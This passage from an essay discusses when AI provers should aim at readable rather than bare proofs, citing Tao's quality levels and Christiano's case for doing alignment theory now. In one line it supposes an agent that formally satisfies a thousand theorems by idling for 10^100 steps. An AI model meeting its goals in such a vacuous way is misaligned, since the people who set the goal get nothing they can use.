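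The case for starting on a higher rung is that provers that produce proofs easily could generate many theorems that guide nobody. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) shows how easily a goal for problem solving can be incomplete. "Solve as many problems as possible" omits checking the solutions, and a goal that includes checking still omits whether other mathematicians can understand them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes Tao's warning that proofs may be produced faster than they are verified, explained and used. An extreme example would be a thousand theorems on rung 1, each satisfied by an agent that idles for 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

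The right starting point depends on how the proof will be used. Tao calls the lowest of four levels of proof quality a "bare proof", which shows that a theorem is true but is hard to build on. A bare proof is enough for a rung 4 statement about a system that someone is about to run, because only the number matters. A rung 1 theorem is useful mainly for the ideas in its proof, so an unreadable million-line proof would be much less useful. Its author should ask for a readable proof and then try to extract the constants.

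Strong provers also change the case for doing alignment theory at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in 2026, argues against waiting for future AI systems to do the work faster. He puts the chance that current alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If they do, developers would probably have months or years to find a replacement, not decades. Human attention would be scarce, and people would find it hard to judge quickly whether to trust an AI system's solution in unfamiliar territory. Work that people had already organized into clear technical problems would be much easier to hand over.

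Christiano gives ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, so this is an argument for a gamble. But its point about preparation applies to conjectures in general. Language models already do a growing share of ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of it. Finding a proof now takes little effort, but people who know what the theorem is for still have to decide what "mechanistic" should mean, or what counts as harm in a world with an overseer. They can start on this before the provers improve.
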